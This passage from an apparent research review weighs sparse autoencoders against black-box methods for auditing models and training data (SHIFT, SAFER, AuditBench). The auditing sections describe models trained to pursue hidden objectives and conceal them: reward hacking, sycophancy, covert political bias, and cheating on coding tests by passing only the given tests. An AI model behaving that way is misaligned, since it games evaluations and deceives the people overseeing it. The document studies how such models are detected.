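Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this kind of inspection into a general tool for analysing data. They run each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest value of each SAE feature. To compare two datasets, they look for features that are active in many more texts in one than in the other. To find strange correlations, they look for pairs of features that occur together unusually often although their labels have little to do with each other. They measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

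NPMI = log( p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ) / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts in which feature i is active, and p(i, j) is the share in which both features are. NPMI is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose "Croatian" and "emoji" are each active in 10 of 1,000 texts. If they were unrelated, we would expect both to be active in about 0.1 texts. If both are active in five texts, NPMI is log 50 / log 200, or about 0.74.

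Jiang and colleagues tested this by hiding ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. The test favoured the SAE method, because the planted combinations were the kind it searches for. The researchers also studied a less artificial case, the training data of the open model Tulu 3. There, the SAE method led them to a format for maths prompts that makes the model add "I hope it is correct" to its answer.

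They also compared the answers of different chatbots. The SAE method found larger differences on average than a language model that read pairs of answers, and the language model used two to eight times as many tokens. This comparison leaves out the training of the SAE, which Goodfire had already done.

Two months later, Kempf and colleagues compared an adapted version of the SAE method with an improved language-model method on three pairs of models, and the advantage largely disappeared. (Neel Nanda worked on both studies.) The two methods scored about equally on the accuracy, frequency and interest of their findings. The language model described differences more generally, while the SAE method tended to report details. When a new version of Gemini used more tables, for example, the language model reported tables and the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language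 model found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Both methods failed to detect that a version of Gemma had been deliberately trained to assume its user is a woman. They examined only the answers that Kempf and colleagues collected, and those answers never stated the assumption explicitly. An SAE applied to Gemma's own activations might have detected it, so this failure isn't evidence against using SAEs that way.

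### Removing a bias without labels for it

Sometimes an investigator knows what the fault is but has no data that separates it from the right answer. SHIFT, the method that SAEBench later automated, is meant for this case. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied it to a classifier that they had trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature in the language model, Pythia-70M, affects the classifier's predictions, and keep the most influential ones. This left 67 features.
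2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to profession. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still switched off.

Marks and colleagues used biographies of male nurses and female professors only to score the result. They could not carry out step 2 with neurons, because almost none of the neurons made sense to a person.

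*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports a much simpler method that also works, which is to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and train an ordinary probe on the remaining text. The last column of this table gives the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession it classifies least accurately.

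| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| SHIFT on 10 features of the input tokens only | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT on the other 45 features only | 84% | 58.5% |
| Deleting gendered words, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Most of SHIFT's effect came from ten features at the very start of the model, where activations represent little more than individual tokens. The task therefore didn't require features for anything more abstract than "she" and "he".

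Word deletion's tie with SHIFT depends partly on the layer. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, word deletion reached only 86.5%. Choosing layer 1 because it scored best on the balanced biographies requires labels that the task assumes nobody has. Word deletion also requires the investigator to know about the bias already, whereas a person reading through 67 features might discover it. But the post is right in its main criticism, that a bias that a list of pronouns can remove is a poor test of a method intended for biases that no word list captures, such as a preference for flattering answers over correct ones.

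### Preference data for reward models

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied features to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, so wrong marks can teach a chatbot bad habits. Shi and colleagues trained an SAE on a reward model's activations and compared each feature's total activity on the preferred answers, h⁺, with its total on the rejected ones, h⁻:

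s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative scores and gave 32 of them the top rating. The researchers used these 32 to rank about 102,000 pairs by how much safer the preferred answer looked than the rejected one.

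They tested the ranking in two ways. Flipping the labels of the highest-ranked pairs should damage safety if the features track it, and removing the lowest-ranked pairs should help if many of those have bad labels. They trained new reward models on the changed data and compared the SAE ranking with random choice and with a ranking by the gap between the two answers' rewards. These are the scores on the safety and chat parts of a standard benchmark for reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters:

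| Change to the data | Pairs chosen by | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Flip 5% of labels | Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Flip 5% of labels | Reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Flip 5% of labels | SAE features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Remove 4% of pairs | Random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
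| Remove 4% of pairs | Reward gap | 92.8 | 88.8 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
| Remove 4% of pairs | SAE features | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |

Flipping the pairs selected by the features reduced safety scores by about 20 points without hurting chat, while flipping pairs selected by reward gap hurt both. This is good evidence that the features pick out pairs that matter for safety.

The case for repairing data is weaker. Removing 4% of pairs improved safety by less than two points, and that was the best result from the five amounts the researchers tried. With random removal, the smaller model's safety score ranged from 91.2 to 93.0. The SAE ranking came first at all five amounts on both models, so the gain is probably real. But the scores don't show how many of the removed pairs had wrong labels, which people could check by reading a sample.

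SAFER is also only partly a discovery method, since GPT-4o kept the features that matched a concept named in advance. The comparison includes neither a language model asked to rate the safety of each pair directly nor a dense probe trained to do the same.

### Auditing games

The best-known test of finding unknown problems in a model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and others at Anthropic published in 2025. They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited flaws that this training had not rewarded, so it had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams looked for the problem without knowing what it was, and three found it. The successful teams used methods such as examining SAE features, trying to trick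 the model into revealing its aim, and searching its training data. The fourth team could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

SAEs were useful here, but the teams combined several tools, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs added. Semantic search, which finds training texts by meaning rather than exact wording, was also a strong baseline. Marks concluded that it is easier to understand training data without interpretability than the researchers had realised. An outside auditor who can't see the training data couldn't use semantic search this way.

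Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. But the team had also used this game to develop the agent.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used 56 games instead of one in *AuditBench*. Each game used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It won an investigation if any of its ten final guesses was right.

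With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tools raised this to between 52% and 58% without needing access to the model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as the openings of documents for the target to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

SAEs did make a clear difference in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it also had the SAE. Features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

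In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and never tested for cheating. A more capable agent might have followed up this lead, so part of the SAE's poor result may be due to Haiku. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama, before anyone planted the behaviours.

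AuditBench shows that prompting tools beat SAEs on the easier models. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models.

### Predicting what would change an answer

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested explanations of model behaviour that nobody had planted. One agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers and edits the prompt to find the cause, sampling 30 new answers after each edit. For example, Gemma made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent it. A second agent then reads the original exchange and estimates the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour.

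Some of these predicting agents could also use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). None of the three tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually contained the odd behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but the agent could already see these in the text. They almost never indicated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

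The experiment tests explanation more than discovery, because the predicting agent is told both the behaviour and a possible cause. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple. Karvonen and colleagues still think such tools can provide evidence about a model's internal states, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

### Three views of what interpretability is for

In the discussion of the DeepMind post, where Marks had objected to judging SAEs by sparse probes, three researchers disagreed about which tasks would be better. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated, and most of it to overseeing a model's thinking when no available data isolates the part that matters. Suppose human judges reward a model for answers they believe are correct. A model that reports what it believes and one that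 reports what the judges believe get the same rewards wherever the judges are right. If the judges can't recognise their own mistakes, they can't collect examples that separate the two models. SHIFT was meant as a small demonstration of how to handle such cases.

Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice, because developers could put the same effort into creating the missing data. Marks thought the argument for using interpretability here was still valid, even though deleting words had worked.

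A harder version of SHIFT could test this. Researchers could train a reward model on data in which correct answers always agree with the user's opinion, have a person remove the features for agreement, and then score the model on hidden examples where the user is wrong. If removing features worked better than training on examples that a language model had written to separate agreement from correctness, the result would support Marks. If the written examples worked as well, the commenter's objection would look right.

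Nanda thought most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses, and leaned towards making these the field's central focus. The planted correlations and the Tulu 3 phrase support this view, while the AuditBench results and the near-tie in the study by Kempf and colleagues weaken it. The support would be stronger if investigators using SAEs found, and later confirmed, faults that a language model with the same budget missed. If language models keep finding the same faults for less money, SAEs would add little even on the task that suits them best.

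Rajamanoharan regarded SAEs as one unsupervised technique among many, comparable to clustering, and no longer expected them to reveal the directions a model really uses. They could still suggest hypotheses, but it was unclear whether they did so better than black-box methods, which need neither access to a model's internals nor a trained SAE. Methods that only read or prompt the model have since done better in AuditBench and the prediction experiment. Rajamanoharan also thought that black-box methods might stop being enough as models change. Researchers could look for evidence of this in AuditBench's hardest models, where prompting already fails to help. If an SAE trained on those models found behaviours that prompting missed, that would be a reason to do the extra work of training one.
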